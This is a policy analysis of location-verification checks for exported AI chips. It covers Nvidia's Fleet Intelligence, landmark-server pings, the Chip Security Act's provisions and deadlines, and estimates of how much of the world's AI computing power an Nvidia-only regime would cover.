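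Trade associations had argued that the technology must be "validated at a global deployment scale" before Congress requires it. *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign document from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund in favour of the bill, calls this a "Catch-22" because nobody can ever produce the proof if the associations also oppose deployment at that scale. The document also quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop".

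The complaint is fair, but it doesn't show that the technology is ready. "Feasible to develop" means that engineers could build it, and a legal mandate also needs known error rates. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that tracking at scale would require vast infrastructure and reliable international cooperation, and that a location means little without its context. A GPU in Singapore might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. The infrastructure looks less daunting, since IAPS's higher estimate is 500 landmark servers. The objection about context is stronger, and CSET's researchers share it.

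The two sides are partly talking about different things. Newsroom America reports that the bill as drafted would also accept facility inspections or attestations by companies. A company can plainly arrange an inspection, but no one has tested a ping-based system on hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners have money at stake. A staged trial is the obvious way out of the Catch-22, because it can be large enough to measure error rates without being worldwide.

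### What would carry over to other vendors

The landmark servers would work almost unchanged with other vendors' chips. They measure how long a chip takes to reply, whoever designed it, and the calibration between delay and distance depends on the network. If a trial found that servers in Singapore, Jakarta and Bangkok could reliably clear data centres in Malaysia, AMD's customers there could use the same servers.

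The method would need some adjustment for companies with their own networks. IAPS advises against placing landmarks in data centres that route traffic over a private backbone, since this can distort the delays. Google and Amazon both run large private networks, so the error rates from a trial among neoclouds might not apply to them. Any owner would also have to open its firewall to the landmarks. For sites with no outside connection, the bill would allow on-site audits or certification by an American company that controls the chips, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

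Keys carry over less well to other designers' chips. Those designers have the basic technology. Google puts a security chip called Titan in its servers, Amazon's cloud servers rely on its Nitro security hardware, and AMD's server processors can sign statements about their own state. But a key elsewhere in the server proves only that the server replied, and it could still reply after someone removed the accelerators. For a comparable check, each accelerator would need its own protected key, or a link to the server's key that breaks if someone removes the accelerator.

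A shared design could narrow the gap. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have jointly developed Caliptra, an open design for the protected circuit that holds a chip's first key. Ansari reports that one group of researchers recommends Caliptra or the similar OpenTitan for a more ambitious processor that would enforce limits on computing. Each company would still have to implement the design correctly, and an attack test on Nvidia's version would not cover the others.

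Attestation software is also vendor-specific. AMD would have to record reference values for its own firmware and run or commission a service to check them, as Nvidia does. A successful trial on Blackwell would not show that attestation works on Nvidia's own Hopper chips, let alone on a rival's.

Products also differ in how the reply leaves the machine. Most accelerators can't communicate with a landmark server directly, so the host machine's central processor (CPU) has to relay the signed messages. IAPS warns that the CPU must not be able to copy the accelerator's credentials or use them remotely. Products that place the two close together are safer in this respect because they are harder to separate. Nvidia's GB300 systems pair GPUs with Nvidia's own CPUs, and AMD's MI300A combines both in one package, but many other servers mix parts from several companies. A trial should report results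 for each arrangement separately.

A trial on Nvidia chips can't test how well the rules would work for companies that design and run their own chips, such as Google and Amazon. When a neocloud runs Nvidia GPUs, Nvidia issues the keys and the neocloud is the company under scrutiny. Google designs the TPU, controls its keys and runs most of the data centres that contain it, so a signature from a TPU would largely be Google vouching for itself. This may not matter much for smuggling, since Google has little reason to ship its own chips to a forbidden buyer. It would matter a great deal for an agreement to limit training, because Google would be one of the companies under inspection.

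Huawei is the extreme case. The United States has no export-control reason to track Huawei's Ascend chips inside China. An international agreement might require tracking them, but foreign inspectors would then have to trust keys that Huawei had installed, just as Chinese inspectors would have to trust Nvidia's. A trial in Malaysia would not reassure either group, whatever its result.

### A trial that would settle something

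The organisers would have to choose the sample by site, because GPUs in the same building share a network connection, and a slow connection could make 10,000 of them look suspicious at once. A trial with 100,000 GPUs in 20 data centres would therefore provide little evidence about the rate of false alarms. If a test produces no errors in n independent attempts, the organisers can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below 3/n. No false alarms at 300 sites would put the rate of falsely flagged sites below 1 percent, and a limit of 0.1 percent would require 3,000 sites.

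Even a small false-alarm rate matters because most GPUs are where they should be. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 monitored GPUs have moved illegally and the system detects 90 percent of them. If it also flags 1 percent of the other 99,000, BIS receives 900 correct alarms and 990 false ones. If the false-alarm rate falls to 0.1 percent, BIS receives only 99 false alarms, and nine out of ten alarms are correct.

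The assumption that 1 percent have moved is a guess. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s to China through 2025. The range is wide, and smugglers would probably avoid any chips in a public trial, so the organisers couldn't rely on real cases to measure detection. They would have to create test cases.

The organisers could test detection by secretly moving servers between two permitted countries and treating one of them as forbidden. If the system noticed all of 60 independent moves, it would very probably catch at least 95 percent of similar moves. Some moves should be short, since a shipment from Malaysia to China is much easier to notice than one across the Taiwan Strait. The organisers should also record how many days each detection took. A sudden change in a chip's usual reply time might reveal a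 move early, although IAPS cautions that a change in the network can look the same.

The trial should also test whether a chip's silence is a useful sign of smuggling. A chip in a warehouse or a shipping crate can't reply, and a smuggler can disconnect a GPU instead of faking its location. But honest owners also turn machines off, repair them and sell them. The trial should measure what share of honest owners' servers are still silent after a week, a month and three months, and inspectors should visit a random sample of the silent ones. If only one in a thousand of the honest owners' servers stays silent for three months without an explanation, a regulator can reasonably treat such silence as a lead. If one in 20 does, treating it as a lead would swamp BIS with innocent cases.

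Independent attackers should then try to defeat the system, with real hardware, physical access and a budget. Nvidia shouldn't choose the attackers, but it would have to help. Tee and Happel expect that securing their fingerprints would take several rounds of attack and repair, and say that inside knowledge of the GPU would make this much easier. The useful result would be an estimate of what it costs to defeat the system. If faking one chip's location costs $50 once someone has written the software, the system is useless. If it takes a specialist laboratory several weeks and destroys some of the chips, most smugglers will give up, though a government might not.

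Ansari proposes a suitable standard that separates commercial cheats from well-resourced groups and from states. Under it, hardware should make tampering evident, as international nuclear inspections do, but not necessarily impossible. The attack team should therefore report whether each successful method left traces an inspector could find.

IAPS estimates that landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, or $25 to $125 per GPU if the system covers 100,000 of them and a tenth of that if it covers a million. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund values 140,000 smuggled chips at $5 billion to $7 billion, or roughly $36,000 to $50,000 each, so even $125 a year is well under 1 percent of a chip's price. Investigating alarms would probably cost more than the servers, so a trial should count the staff hours that owners and inspectors spend on each alarm, including false ones.

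Before the trial begins, the organisers should publish the error rates that would count as success, so that neither Nvidia nor the bill's supporters can change them afterwards. They should publish the results, broken down by country and chip generation, before any mandate takes effect. The attack team could publish how often its methods worked and what they cost without revealing the details. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* considers only measures that a government could introduce within about a year, and a trial of existing software could plausibly keep to a similar schedule.

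Even a thorough trial would not measure how much smuggling such checks would deter, which Feldgoise told Tavenner is unknowable. It would be easier to test whether the system works with other vendors' chips. If the organisers included a few dozen sites with AMD accelerators from the start, they would learn which parts of the system depended on Nvidia before a regulator wrote those parts into a rule.

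## How could a rule for Nvidia be extended to every chip designer?

The most likely route is a law that covers every designer from the start. Congressional leaders have agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to this year's defence bill. The act would require a check against diversion for advanced AI chips sent abroad, whoever designed them, although the Commerce Department could demand more of Nvidia than of its rivals. It would not apply to chips inside the United States, so even its widest version would do little to govern training.

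BIS could impose some of the same requirements through export licences under its existing powers. Pressure from buyers or from Nvidia would probably achieve little unless a rule backed it.

### The bill's progress

Legislators introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version on 26 March 2026. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), the sponsor, Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga, said the bill had benefited from the administration's technical assistance and from industry feedback.

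On 28 June, Huizenga (2026) proposed a further revision in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which would add it to the House version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill. The House passed its NDAA on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). It is unclear whether the House adopted Huizenga's amendment, but this matters less now because leaders of both chambers have been negotiating a single final text.

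*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the only approval still outstanding was that of Tim Scott, whose Senate Banking Committee oversees export controls. He signalled his support for the chip bills for the first time on 3 December, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The final text was due within days but was not yet public on 4 December. Until it appears, the June amendment is the best guide to what the act would do, though negotiators may have changed it.

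Scott cleared two other bills at the same time. The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Its sponsor, Jim Banks, had already placed it in a Senate version of the NDAA in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron. Of the three bills, only the Chip Security Act would require checks on where a chip goes after export.

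Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, so the bills have a good chance of becoming law. But Congress could still remove them at the last minute. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, lobbied successfully to remove another export measure, the GAIN AI Act, from that year's NDAA. The House version of this year's NDAA also contains a disputed bill on voter eligibility, which could delay the whole package.

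### Which chips the act would cover

The June amendment identifies products by their export classification numbers, the codes that BIS uses to decide which goods need a licence, and does not name Nvidia or any other company. The most important numbers are 3A090, for advanced chips, and 4A090, for computers that contain them. The amendment also covers "functionally equivalent or substantially similar items".

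These codes set the technical threshold. BIS calculates a chip's total processing performance by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Since 2023 the main threshold has been 4,800 points. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800 and AMD's MI300X about 20,900, so the act would cover both with no need to decide which companies matter.

Using an existing threshold saves time, because exporters already use it to classify their products. But a designer can make a chip that scores just below a published threshold, as Nvidia did with its weaker chips for China. The Commerce Department would have to keep the list of covered products up to date, though its main instruction under the amendment is to keep the list narrow. The amendment excludes CPUs, network switches and anything that the maker neither designed nor marketed for data centres.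 A powerful gaming card would therefore not be covered, even if it scored more than 4,800.

The amendment is less precise about who must comply. Commerce would have to ask for public comment on which "categories of persons" the rule should bind. It could not interpret the act as binding a manufacturer such as TSMC unless that company had also designed the chip. The obvious candidates are the designer, the exporter and the foreign owner, and Commerce might well divide the duties among them.

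### What would count as a check

Commerce could accept any of four kinds of "chip security mechanism":

- periodic audits or inventories at the site where the owner may keep the chips;
- periodic statements by an American company, or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for;
- ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server;
- anything else that shows "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chips.

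An American company that chose to make statements would have to certify that it kept continuous, secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal.

This choice makes the rule much easier to extend. AMD could arrange audits while it built software comparable to Fleet Intelligence. Google could vouch for the TPUs in its European data centres, which it already controls. Neither company would need Nvidia's technology, and neither could plausibly claim that an inventory was infeasible.

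The drawback is that an industry-wide rule might consist largely of paperwork. Congressman John Moolenaar praised the bill in March for "implementing location verification", but the June text does not oblige Commerce to require location pings from anyone. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, adds that an owner who knows when a periodic audit is due can move incriminating equipment beforehand. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the objection is sound, and nuclear inspectors rely on random or short-notice visits for this reason. Commerce could fix the problem by requiring unannounced audits in its final rule.

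### From assessment to final rule

Commerce would first assess the available mechanisms and their costs. It would have to consult chip companies, security experts and academics, then recommend mechanisms that were effective, feasible and affordable. All the deadlines below except the last run from the day the act becomes law.

| Deadline | Step | If the president signs in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
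| 210 days | Report to Congress on the proposed mechanisms | July 2027 |
| 270 days | Proposed rule | September 2027 |
| 1 year | Final rule | December 2027 |
| 2 years | First assessment of stronger mechanisms | December 2028 |
| Up to 2 years after that assessment | Stronger mechanisms may become compulsory | December 2030 |

During the first assessment, Commerce would also have to "develop incentives for facilitating industry-wide incorporation" of the mechanisms. The amendment provides no money for this and does not specify the incentives. But the report to Congress must include any recommendations for relaxing the limits on where companies may export chips with the mechanisms. The most likely incentive is therefore easier access to foreign markets, which AMD would value as much as Nvidia would.

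A change in wording between the March and June versions gives Commerce a good deal of control over its own obligations. The March version, which Rehman quotes, required reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June version requires it only "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" that Commerce itself makes. If Commerce recommended only annual inventories, the final rule could require nothing more.

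The act also limits how much a trial could contribute, because the first rule must use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the act becomes law. A trial on Nvidia's chips that finished in late 2027 might help Commerce choose between existing techniques, but any technique it showed to be possible for the first time would probably have to wait for the later round of stronger mechanisms. In that round, Commerce must also estimate what it would cost to defeat the mechanisms on a large scale. The act is right to require this estimate, but Commerce would produce it about a year after the first rule took effect.

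### Room for an Nvidia-first phase

Commerce could vary its requirements "by geographical region and by party", taking account of national security, foreign policy and the risk of diversion. The amendment does not define "party", which could mean a customer or an exporter, and perhaps a chip designer.

On the widest reading, Commerce could start with Nvidia. Commerce's final rule might require pings for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Malaysia, where the risk of diversion is high, and accept audits for AMD's chips there. Two years later, once AMD had suitable software, Commerce could require pings for both. Nvidia would have little ground to complain, since its chips are the ones smugglers are known to want and it already has the software.

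The clause would require some mechanism for every covered chip sent abroad. Commerce could vary the mechanism but could not leave out AMD or Google. This removes one weakness of the voluntary approach, which obliges no one to extend the rule beyond Nvidia. But Commerce would have no duty to bring the requirements together over time, so AMD's customers could still be filling in inventories in 2032 while Nvidia's customers answered pings.

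A company that objected to its treatment would have trouble in court, because the amendment adopts the procedures of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts export-control decisions from most of the usual grounds for judicial review. Companies would do better to lobby Commerce, the White House or Congress, and Nvidia is well placed to lobby all three.

### The waiver for foreign competition

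Commerce would also have to compare foreign AI chips with American ones each year. It could then waive any of the act's requirements, but only if it found that the mechanisms placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security, and that its other export-control powers had failed to deal with a large volume of foreign chips outside the rule. It would have to send Congress a detailed quantitative case at least 30 days before issuing a waiver.

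The clause is evidently meant for chips like Huawei's. Suppose data centres in Malaysia and the Gulf began to buy Ascend chips in large numbers because nobody monitored them. American designers would argue that the checks were costing them sales without reducing the computing power available to China. If Commerce agreed, it could waive the checks on American chips. Coverage would already have shrunk as buyers switched to unmonitored chips, and the waiver would shrink it further by ending monitoring of the American chips that were still being sold.

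The three findings would be hard to make, and for now no foreign designer offers a close substitute for Nvidia's best products. Companies could still ask for relief at each annual comparison. However, Nvidia could not cite competition from AMD or Google, because the waiver depends on foreign chips.

### Why the act would remain an export regime

Three limits come from a list of things the act would not direct Commerce to do. Commerce would not have to require a kill switch or geofencing (which stops a chip from working outside an approved area), mandate any location check that needs physical changes to the hardware, or apply any requirement to chips in the United States. The list does not ban Commerce from taking these steps, and a separate clause preserves its powers under other laws. But an official who wanted to go further could not rely on this act.

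The act's most important limit is that it doesn't cover chips used domestically. A company could train a frontier model in Texas on any number of Nvidia GPUs or Google TPUs without coming under the act. The limit also makes the act less effective against smuggling. GPUs bought in Texas and smuggled to Hong Kong might have no working check, since the act doesn't require one for domestic use.

The hardware limit rules out the features that might reveal what a chip is computing. A tamper-resistant meter and a licensing system that an owner cannot remove both need new silicon. The limit also affects designers whose existing chips lack well-protected keys. Commerce could hardly demand a secure ping from those chips, so it would have to accept audits or company statements until the designers chose to improve the chips.

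Without a kill switch, people would have to enforce the act. Breaking it would count as breaking export-control law, which carries fines and prison sentences. The final rule could also require a report to BIS if a mechanism still could not confirm that a chip was where it should be after a reasonable time for repairs. That would improve on Fleet Intelligence, where a server that stops reporting shows up only as a blank entry on a dashboard and no one has to explain it.

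The act would also let Commerce keep a register of every covered chip sent abroad, with its location and current user, and demand the necessary information from anyone who designs, makes, sells or distributes the chips. The register may be the most industry-wide part of the scheme, because it could list AMD accelerators counted by hand alongside Nvidia GPUs that had responded to a ping. BIS could then see for the first time how many of each had gone to a given country.

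Extending the Chip Security Act to domestic training would take new legislation. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, told the December hearing that she would fight in the coming Congress to "rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence", according to Hendrix. But the two parties agree on the act because both want to keep advanced chips from China, and many legislators who support that goal don't want to restrict American companies at home.

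### Nvidia's practice as proof of feasibility

A regulator can also extend a requirement by pointing out that one firm already meets it. The wording "feasible and appropriate" supports this argument. If the act passes in December, Commerce could point out that Nvidia was already estimating locations for more than 100,000 GPUs when it passed. Nvidia's own trade association warned in March that such checks might be infeasible, but that warning would then be hard to defend for software like Nvidia's.

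BIS would not strictly need the act for this, because it already attaches conditions to export licences and could base one on what Nvidia does now. But the evidence would support only a limited rule. Fleet Intelligence shows that a wealthy company can monitor its newest chips with the customer's help, but not that the system resists a dishonest customer or that a small designer could build something similar within a year. A careful regulator would therefore require a result, such as reliably establishing which country a chip is in, and give smaller designers longer to achieve it.

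The approach may also discourage the progress it depends on. If every voluntary improvement becomes next year's legal minimum, a company has a reason to improve slowly or to keep quiet about what it can do. Economists call this the ratchet effect, and it might help explain why Nvidia's representatives, by Foster's account, told him in private that tracking was possible but never put it in writing. A regulator could weaken the effect by rewarding the first company to offer a feature, for instance with faster licences.

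### Export licences and the remote-access rule

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) greatly increased the number of transactions in which licences could serve as that reward. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) controls exports to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) puts the threshold at 12 million points of processing performance, equivalent to about 760 H100s. Data centres already above it have until 17 February 2027 to comply.

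The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership. BIS has also warned that countries which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter licensing.

The rule extends licensing to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, and lets Commerce add more. It does not require anyone to use monitoring software, but it could make the software necessary in practice.

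Suppose two neoclouds in Johor apply for licences, one to import 5,000 Nvidia GPUs and the other 5,000 AMD accelerators. BIS has to judge whether either might divert its chips. The first neocloud attaches a signed Fleet Intelligence report on the GPUs it already owns, and the second attaches a spreadsheet. If BIS approves the first application in a month and the second in six, AMD's customers will ask AMD for a comparable tool, and AMD will have to build one even though no regulation requires it.

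Nvidia is already collecting much of the information a licence applicant would need. It now asks neoclouds for a list of their customers and each customer's needs before it allocates any GPUs, according to Faisal, who cites a report in The Information. Nvidia declined to comment on that report, but it has said publicly that it will apply the remote-access rules to GPU servers worldwide, Martin reports. A neocloud that has satisfied Nvidia will have most of its licence application ready, while one that buys elsewhere may have to gather all the information itself.

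Several things could stall this route. BIS has not said that it will favour monitored chips, and if it handles every application slowly, monitoring brings no advantage. Licensing decisions are largely confidential, so rivals might not learn what BIS wanted. A new administration could also change the practice without changing the rule. Companies can comment on the rule until about 18 January 2027, so supporters of location checks could ask for a published standard that any vendor's tool could meet.

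The largest gap is that the rule excludes American companies in the five added countries if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. Amazon and Google could therefore fill data centres in Malaysia with their own chips without a licence, so faster licences would not benefit them there. Licences can put pressure on AMD through its foreign customers, but they have little effect on chips that companies design for their own use.

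### Pressure from buyers and from Nvidia

Buyers, lenders and insurers could spread the practice without help from BIS. A neocloud that runs both Nvidia and AMD hardware might want one way to monitor all of it. A bank that lends against GPUs has its own reasons to know where they are, and an insurer might too. If enough of them demanded the same evidence from every vendor, AMD would have to supply it.

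There is little sign so far of buyers pressing other chip designers to offer monitoring. The customers known to have chosen Fleet Intelligence freely wanted it for maintenance, and a maintenance tool doesn't have to withstand a dishonest owner. Some buyers will also prefer a rival's chips because they come without monitoring. A company that designs chips for its own data centres has no outside chip buyer to demand it. Governments that buy computing services could do more by requiring monitoring in their contracts, whatever kind of chip is used.

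Nvidia has a commercial reason to want its rivals bound by a similar rule, because its new rule for neoclouds burdens only its own customers. Its behaviour towards the AI OVERWATCH Act suggests it can change sides when circumstances change. According to Faisal, Banks complained at the December hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his bill and was now "saying you're for it". Huang said he did not recall the comment. Supporting the bill would cost Nvidia little, because it has already told investors to expect no revenue from China and the bill's ban would also apply to AMD.

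Nvidia's interest in extending location checks is probably weaker. Demand for its GPUs still exceeds supply, so if one neocloud refuses the software, another will buy the chips. Nvidia would care about AMD's exemption if it began to lose sales. By then it might find it easier to relax its own requirement than to persuade Congress to impose the same one on AMD. It might also support a general rule written around its own software, which would hold competitors to terms that suited Nvidia.

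### Huawei and other designers beyond American law

American export controls can apply to a chip that a foreign firm designed and a foreign factory made if the factory used American technology, and almost every advanced factory does. BIS already presumes that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted AI chip unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. The November rule gives manufacturers fewer ways to show this when the designer is based in a country that needs a licence for such chips. A designer there could therefore need a licence if it relies on TSMC, and BIS could make monitoring a condition of that licence.

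Huawei is different because it can have its chips made in China. BIS warned in 2025 that anyone who used certain Ascend chips might be breaking American export controls, since Huawei had probably relied on American technology to develop or produce them. That warning may deter a bank in Singapore from using the chips, but it doesn't enable BIS to make Huawei install a key, answer a ping or admit an inspector. The MATCH Act's restrictions on chipmaking machines might limit how many chips Huawei can produce, but they would not help regulators monitor those chips.

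Bringing Huawei into the regime would require an agreement with China, and the Chip Security Act is a poor starting point for one. It aims to stop chips from reaching China, so it offers Beijing nothing in return for cooperation. Chinese regulators have already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, and they would be at least as suspicious of an American request to monitor Huawei's chips.

An agreement between the United States and China to limit training would need checks that each country could apply to the other, including checks on chips that never cross a border. Most of Huawei's chips are in China, and most of the data centres that would interest Chinese inspectors are in the United States. The act exempts those data centres completely. To offer China a reciprocal arrangement, the US government would first need legal authority to monitor chips at home, whichever American company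 designed them.

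## How much computing would an Nvidia-only regime miss?

An Nvidia-only regime would probably miss more than nine-tenths of the world's AI computing power. Nvidia designed the chips that provide about three-fifths of that power, but a rule for its chips would reach only those that support the feature and belong to an operator who has to use it. Most of the others belong to American cloud companies, and neither Nvidia's own requirement nor the Chip Security Act would make those companies report on chips in the United States.

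### Who designs the chips and who owns them

Nvidia designed about half of the AI chips that the five largest designers had shipped by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Nvidia's chips provided more than 66 percent of the computing power because they are faster on average.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. It divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the number an H100 can perform. One of Google's seventh-generation TPUs counts as about 2.3 H100s. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* uses the same unit for shipments in the last quarter of 2025.

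| Designer | H100-equivalents shipped, October to December 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% |

Nvidia's share may have slipped since then. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) put it at about three-fifths in November. Google's share is probably rising. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google with TPUs, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second.

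All these figures are estimates, because the companies rarely disclose exact sales. Most of Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence intervals extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central figure. The group is most confident about Nvidia, which has disclosed the most, and least confident about Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, so Nvidia's true share is slightly lower than the table shows.

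Ownership of AI computing power is more concentrated than a list of chip designers would suggest. Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, or 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of those came from its TPUs (estimated range 3.1 to 4.5 million).

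Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips or computing they rented abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled, which would be about a third of China's total.

Epoch AI used customs records to estimate that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18 percent for all other countries combined.

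### Frontier models trained on other chips

Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, which its model card for Gemini 3 Pro lists as the training hardware. Anthropic has said it trains Claude on TPUs, Trainium chips and Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia supplies only about 10 percent of Anthropic's computing, according to *老黄罕见认错！Anthropic市值暴涨10%，万亿巨兽算力却只给英伟达10%* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Claude runs on more than a million Trainium chips, according to Peake's *AI Chip Architectures*, though running a model is not the same as training it.

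In 2025, the Chinese company Huawei reported that it had trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 of its own Ascend chips. This showed that a developer could train a very large model without Nvidia chips, although Pangu was not among the world's most capable models.

There are probably other examples known only to the developers. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its platform in May 2026 and found that few developers name their training hardware.

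Huang disputes that these cases amount to a trend. In an interview that 新智元 quotes, he said that Anthropic is an exception and accounts for all the growth in TPUs and Trainium. But Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that OpenAI also intends to buy TPUs and that Oracle will rent them out, which would make Google's in-house chip partly a merchant chip.

JPMorgan strategist Michael Cembalest calculated that Nvidia GPUs make up only 39 percent of the computing that frontier labs have contracted to buy. *摩根大通分析师：英伟达AI算力合约份额从83%降至39%* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, contrasts this with Nvidia's 83 percent share of AI chip revenue between 2023 and 2025. The comparison overstates the drop, because the 39 percent covers a few labs' future contracts, while the 83 percent covers past sales to all buyers. Still, the labs that matter most for training seem to be moving away from Nvidia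 faster than other buyers.

### Coverage as a product of four shares

An Nvidia-only regime can check a chip only if Nvidia designed it, it supports the feature, its operator has to use the feature, and it actually reports. Coverage is therefore a product of four shares:

coverage = Nvidia's share of computing power × the part of that on chips that support the feature × the part of that held by operators bound to use it × the part of that which reports

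Each share has to be measured within the one before it. The third, for instance, is the bound operators' share of supported Nvidia chips, which could be quite different from their share of all chips.

Suppose the shares are 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9. Their product is 0.081, so the regime would cover about 8 percent of the world's AI computing power, even though none of the four shares looks especially low.

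| Factor | Illustrative value | Coverage if this factor alone rose to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's share of computing power | 0.6 | 13.5% |
| Part on chips that support the feature | 0.5 | 16.2% |
| Part held by operators bound to use it | 0.3 | 27.0% |
| Part that reports | 0.9 | 9.0% |

A 10 percent improvement in any factor raises coverage by 10 percent, so the factor with the most room to improve matters most, and here that is the share held by bound operators. Binding everyone who runs a supported Nvidia chip would add about 19 percentage points to coverage. Bringing in every other chip designer on the existing terms would add only about 5, because most of their chips would also belong to operators with no duty to report. But an Nvidia-only regime could not cover more than 60 percent, even if it bound every operator.

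The real values are uncertain, but Epoch AI's data suggest that the illustration is probably too pessimistic about supported chips. Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. If that continued for long enough, more than four-fifths of the world's total would always be less than two years old. Nvidia began shipping Blackwell, the oldest generation that Fleet Intelligence can attest, in quantity about two years ago. It also kept selling Hopper chips, which Fleet Intelligence can't attest, so 0.7 may be a fair guess for the supported share.

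The value for bound operators, however, is probably too high for Nvidia's present rule. The five hyperscalers and China hold all but about 24 percent of the world's computing power. Even if Nvidia designed all of that 24 percent, it would be only 36 percent of Nvidia's total. It also includes American neoclouds such as CoreWeave, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, and businesses, universities and governments with their own servers. Neoclouds based outside the United States might hold 10 percent of Nvidia's computing power.

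With those two changes, the product is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 4 percent. That would still be several times what Fleet Intelligence covers now, since its roughly 100,000 GPUs probably provide less than 1 percent. The 0.9 for reporting is a guess because Nvidia has published no figure for it.

Errors in the factors multiply too. If the second and third values in the original illustration could each be wrong by a factor of 1.5, the true coverage could be anywhere from under 4 percent to 18 percent. Coverage could also fall over time without any change in the rules, for example if buyers switch to rivals' chips. Some had begun to do so by November, according to The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers*.

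### The same regime measured against each goal

These percentages are shares of the world's total AI computing power, which is a poor baseline for either of the two goals. Smugglers want particular chips in particular places, and only a few developers can train a frontier model.

For smuggling, the relevant chips are mainly restricted ones outside the United States and China. Nvidia's share of those at risk might be 95 percent, since the reported cases involve its products. Suppose that 70 percent of them support the feature and that only half of those belong to operators bound by the rules, because fake cloud companies are one of the two main smuggling routes. If 90 percent of the remaining chips report, coverage is about 30 percent. It would be about 60 percent if the government bound every foreign owner. The reporting rate also matters less here, because investigators can follow up on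 chips that fail to report and find some of them.

Most smugglers may not want to switch from Nvidia's chips to a rival's. According to figures from the research firm IDC cited by Tom's Hardware, Nvidia has 55 percent of China's AI chip market and AMD has only 4 percent. Export rules and buyers' preferences both affect those shares, so they are only weak evidence that AMD's chips are a poor substitute.

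For training, the computing power that matters is what the leading developers can use, whether or not they own it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates this for five developers. The last column of the table is simplified from what the companies and their suppliers have disclosed.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90 percent interval | Main chips |
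|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Nvidia |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | TPU |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | TPU, Trainium |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Nvidia |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Nvidia |

The five medians add up to 6.1 million. If OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI used only Nvidia chips, Google DeepMind used none, and Anthropic used them for a tenth of its computing, Nvidia's share of that total would be about 57 percent, close to its share of the whole market.

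The difference comes from the factor for bound operators. All five developers are part of American companies, and most of their chips are probably in the United States, where an export rule does not apply. If the rule reached 5 percent of their Nvidia chips, coverage would be 0.57 × 0.7 × 0.05 × 0.9, or about 2 percent. The same regime could cover 30 percent of the chips at risk of smuggling and almost none of the chips that train frontier models.

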